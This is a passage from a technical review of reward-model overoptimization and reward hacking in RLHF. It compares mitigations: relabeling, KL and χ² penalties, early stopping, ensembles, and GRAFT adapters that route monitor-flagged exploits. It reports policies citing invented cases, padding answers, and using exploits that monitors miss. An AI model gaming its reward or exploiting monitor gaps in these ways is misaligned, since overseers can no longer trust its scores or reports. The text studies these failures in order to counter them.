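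Weighting works only if the old labels cover the new answers. The legal assistant, for example, cited invented cases in one answer out of 10,000 before training and in 37% at λ = 2. A developer with 1,000 old labels has a 90% chance of having none for answers with invented cases, and weighting can't make up for their absence. Even 10,000 old labels would, after weighting, be only about as informative as seven fresh ones.

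Another of their corrections, which they used to count plankton in images from a new year, handles changes in how common each class is. It assumes that the error rates within each class stay the same. Training a policy against a reward model breaks this assumption because it favors poor answers with high scores over poor answers with low scores.

Fresh labels can also show whether further training will help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimator that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight ensures that it is at least as precise as the labels alone. When unlabeled answers are plentiful, the most precise choice is

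best weight = Cov(R, r̂) / Var(r̂).

By the covariance identity, this ratio is also the true reward that training currently gains per additional point of measured reward. In the padding example, it falls from 0.5 at the start to zero at λ = 5, where the true reward peaks, and to −0.5 at λ = 10. At λ = 5, the scores are therefore uncorrelated with the true reward of the policy's answers, and using them at full weight would require twice as many labels as ignoring them.

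A developer could stop training when the estimated covariance approaches zero. In this example, an estimate from 400 fresh labels would have a standard error of about 0.1 near the peak, and the covariance falls by 0.2 for each unit of λ, so the developer could locate the peak to within about one unit of λ. The developer can also use the same answers for the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, which measures several features of the policy's own outputs.

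### Relabeling in rounds

Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh labels and then continue training the policy. Suppose the developer of the padding assistant trains it at λ = 5, fits a new linear reward model to fresh labels, and trains for another round from the current policy. After the first round, average padding has risen by five units and the true gain is 2.5 points. At that level of padding, one more unit makes a response one point worse for readers, so the new reward model is q − p. The second round returns padding to its original level while quality keeps rising, for a total true gain of 10 points. The same amount of training without relabeling would have produced no true gain.

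Waiting too long between rounds undoes this. With λ = 10 in each round, average padding rises to 10 units, falls to 10 units below its original level, then rises to 10 again, and never settles. The swings grow with larger rounds. A linear reward model is accurate only near the answers used to fit it, so the policy must not move too far before the next labels arrive.

Fresh labels also pass on the labelers' own biases. If labelers overrate each unit of padding by 0.2 points, relabeling at λ = 5 brings average padding to one unit above its original level and keeps it there. At that point, the labelers' bias exactly offsets the harm padding does to readers.

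Anthropic was an early user of repeated relabeling. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) describes updating reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, which improved both the data and the models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies the process in a controlled benchmark. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the improvements also became smaller. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could develop. With other starting points, policies often failed to recover from overoptimization in an early round.

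Tan and colleagues made repairs at every step on the policy's newest answers, and these worked better than the single retraining in *Evolving Penalties*. Timing may be one reason, although the tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Better labels or more of them?

Developers must decide whether to spend their labeling budget on more labels or more accurate ones. In *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, Opocher (2026) studies a similar choice for a government that wants to give cash to the small businesses that would benefit most. The benefit depends partly on the owner's business skill, which officials can measure only with error.

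The data came from an experiment in rural India in which entrepreneurs ranked one another, with five rankers for each person. Using the rankings to choose recipients raised average welfare by a few percent compared with using only characteristics such as age or income. If rankings had cost nothing, using fewer rankers would have substantially reduced this gain. But Opocher estimated that with a limited budget, using two rankers per person and including more people in the experiment would be better.

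This result concerns errors in a characteristic used for targeting, whereas a reward model has errors in the outcome itself. The theory also assumes that, among people with the same observed characteristics, measurement errors are independent of true skill. Adding rankers reduces that kind of error but wouldn't correct a prejudice all the rankers share.

When estimating an average reward, the choice between more labels and better labels depends on the budget as well as the bias. Suppose a quick label costs $2 and is 0.3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across answers. A careful expert label costs $20 and is 0.05 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With $200, the mean squared error is 0.13 for quick labels and 0.23 for expert labels, because the budget buys only ten expert labels. With $2,000, the error is 0.09 for quick labels, nearly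 all of it from bias, and 0.03 for expert labels. Expert labels become the better choice at about $420.

A developer can also buy both quick and expert labels, and use the expert labels to correct the quick ones with the prediction-powered formula. This removes the quick labels' bias but leaves the experts' own bias.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual way to contain an unknown error is the KL penalty, which protects against errors that matter only far from the reference policy. But it penalizes useful and harmful movement alike. In the padding example, exactly half of the KL divergence comes from changes in quality and half from changes in padding, whatever the size of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed.

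Early stopping halts training before the measured reward reaches its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that guarantees training never lowers the true reward. The rule requires an upper bound on how much the true and measured rewards can differ, expressed as an angle. Their reasoning resembles Baker's analysis of performance pay.

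For single-turn answers, the average reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so each reward function has a direction in which its average rises fastest. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the measured reward's direction and the true reward's direction, and let φ be the angle between the measured reward's direction and the direction in which training is moving the policy. The angle between the policy's movement and the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ. If φ + θ is below 90°, the average true reward must rise.

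At first, training can move almost straight in the direction of the measured reward. Later, some probabilities reach zero and can't fall further, so the path turns away from that direction and the angle between them, φ, grows. Training should stop when φ reaches 90° − θ, where θ is the largest possible angle between the two rewards. If θ is 30°, training should stop at φ = 60°, where each step still raises the measured reward half as fast as a step of the same size in the measured direction would.

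The guarantee covers every error within the bound, so the rule can stop training too soon when the actual error is less harmful than the worst one. A greater problem is that developers must know the bound, and they can't get it from ordinary test results. On the legal assistant's original answers, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.995, equivalent to an angle of 6°, but that calculation gives almost no weight to answers with invented cases. If the three kinds of answer count equally, the angle is 142°, and the rule would not allow any training.

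### Limiting how much more likely an answer becomes

The χ² penalty of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL penalty does. Their guarantee, derived earlier, depends on the correlation ρ between the measured and the true reward under the reference policy. From the same information, we can calculate the lowest possible gain in true reward exactly.

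Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let m be the gain in measured reward. Part of the change in the answers' relative probabilities is proportional to their scores, and this part has size m. The rest has size √(χ² − m²). The true reward consists of ρ times the measured reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times something uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, this second component is lowest exactly where the policy has made changes that the scores don't explain proportionally, so

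lowest true gain = ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²).

For the legal assistant at λ = 1, this gives 0.71 points, which is also the actual gain. The second term disappears if the policy changes each answer's probability in proportion to its score. A χ² penalty leads to a policy of this kind:

π(y) = π₀(y) · (1 + η · (r̂(y) − average r̂)),

where η measures the strength of optimization and the average is over the reference policy's answers. If the formula gives negative probabilities, the best policy sets those to zero and adjusts the constant so that the rest add up to one. An answer's probability now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, with a large effect on the legal assistant:

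| η | Answers with invented cases | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 40% | −1.40 |

At η = 1, the policy no longer gives poor answers and still rarely cites invented cases. Under a KL penalty, the true reward does not exceed about 0.72 at any λ, because invented cases become common before ordinary poor answers disappear.

The χ² penalty protects much less against a bias that affects ordinary answers. When the score is the sum of quality q and padding p, both rise by the same amount under a χ² penalty, as they do under a KL penalty.

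The penalty is also hard to estimate for long text. If training makes each of an answer's 300 tokens 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes more than two trillion times as likely. A few such answers can account for almost all of the χ² divergence, and a sample may contain none of them. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is about 29 for this answer.

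Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy to maximize the lowest true reward possible under an assumed correlation between the true and measured rewards. This protects against any error consistent with that correlation, including errors that no one has thought of. The guarantee no longer holds if the actual correlation is lower than the developer assumed. If the assumption is too pessimistic, the policy misses useful improvements because training guards against true rewards that nobody considers plausible. Estimating the correlation requires trusted labels.

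Developers can also limit what a high score earns, as the pass/fail cutoff did in math training.

### Training against several reward models

Developers can find some errors without any new labels by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same preferences but have different random starting points. The models' scores tend to agree where training data is plentiful and often differ on unusual answers. Developers can then use a cautious score, such as the lowest in the group or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

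Suppose four of five reward models give the legal assistant's invented cases a score of +5 and the fifth gives them −5. The average is +3, still above the score of 1 for a good answer, so averaging alone would not stop a strongly optimized policy from citing invented cases. Using the lowest score would stop it, but then one mistaken reward model can block a good answer that the other four score correctly.

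Coste and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model in the same way as the OpenAI experiments. With best-of-n, cautious scoring practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%, including when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, cautious scoring always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without hurting performance.

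These results may be more favorable than a developer should expect with human labels. The gold model supplied the labels and the researchers added only random mistakes, so the labels had no bias that every reward model would learn. Errors caused by limited data vary much more between reward models than errors learned from the same labelers.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models gave better results than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final training on preferences. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking. When all the members had similar errors, the policy exploited them, for example by writing answers as lists.

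Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble each add a bonus for padding, which averages 0.8 points per unit and varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. Cautious scoring uses the lowest of the five scores. For heavily padded answers, that score comes from the model with the smallest bonus, which averages about 0.45, so cautious scoring removes a little under half of the bonus. It would remove nothing if all five bonuses were exactly 0.8. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that differs between the models, and agreement is no evidence that an answer deserves its score.

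### Confining what a model learns from detected exploits

A monitor, a program that looks for exploits in a policy's outputs, usually detects some and misses others. Penalizing the detected exploits therefore corrects the reward only partially, and training can then favor the undetected ones.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitor without changing the reward. Its method, GRAFT, keeps a language model's original parameters fixed and adds two sets of new ones, a "retain" adapter meant to hold what the model learns about the task and a "forget" adapter meant to hold what it learns about exploits.

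Both adapters are active while the model attempts the tasks. If the monitor flags an attempt, the training algorithm updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. If it doesn't, the algorithm updates both. In separate practice sessions, usually on tasks without known exploits, the model uses only the retain adapter, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. After training, developers delete the forget adapter. The monitor affects only where the model stores what it learns, so the model never earns more reward by avoiding a flag.

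The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles written as code. Three exploits let the model obtain full reward without solving the puzzle, and the monitor recognized one of them. Penalizing flagged attempts eliminated that exploit, but the model used another in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, up to 38% of attempts used the recognized exploit during training, but almost none used any exploit after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no exploits, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still used exploits in about 22% of attempts, so deleting an adapter was not enough without the routing.

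Ward and colleagues then tested a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments. GRAFT led to fewer exploits than any other method they tried and still improved performance on the intended tasks, though often by less than a penalty did. In these tests, the practice sessions used the same environment with a penalty for flagged attempts, so the final model's training was still under some pressure from the monitor.

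A third experiment used recorded coding sessions instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained exploits, and the researchers labeled a random fifth of those. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on all the sessions, then tested it on 99 new tasks with prompts that told it to look for exploits. The GRAFT model never used an exploit, while the untrained model and a model trained only on the clean sessions used them on about 30% of tasks. Without those instructions, most methods had exploit rates below about 5%, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The researchers note that a model that ignores such instructions isn't necessarily desirable.

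The method can prevent exploits that the monitor never recognized, and the researchers offer three possible reasons. First, a model that already earns full reward from recognized exploits gains little by finding others. Second, the forget adapter may make unrecognized exploits more likely during training, so that they cause smaller updates to the retain adapter. Third, the updates from these exploits may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter has already learned. The first reason fits the 8-billion-parameter experiment, where unrecognized exploits never spread, but it can't explain the coding result, because the recorded sessions were fixed in advance. The evidence for the other two is weak.

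GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns from recognized exploits doesn't carry over to unrecognized ones. The model can also lose useful skills, because unflagged attempts update both adapters and developers later delete the forget adapter. Sometimes the model starts using exploits in every attempt, which leaves no examples of the intended behavior to reward. Without the practice sessions, performance on the intended task fell close to zero in two of the six simple environments.

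The method may not work at all for some biases. A monitor can flag a faked test result, but a small reward for padding affects almost every answer, so there is no clear set of attempts to confine. Better detection could help with flagrant exploits. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for signs of reward hacking in the gradients that training examples produce, and use those signs to select which examples to train on.

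*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the GRAFT work, stresses that the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules, whereas developers would probably use a language model, whose mistakes are harder to characterize. The researchers also chose environments where a penalty was known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in ordinary training.
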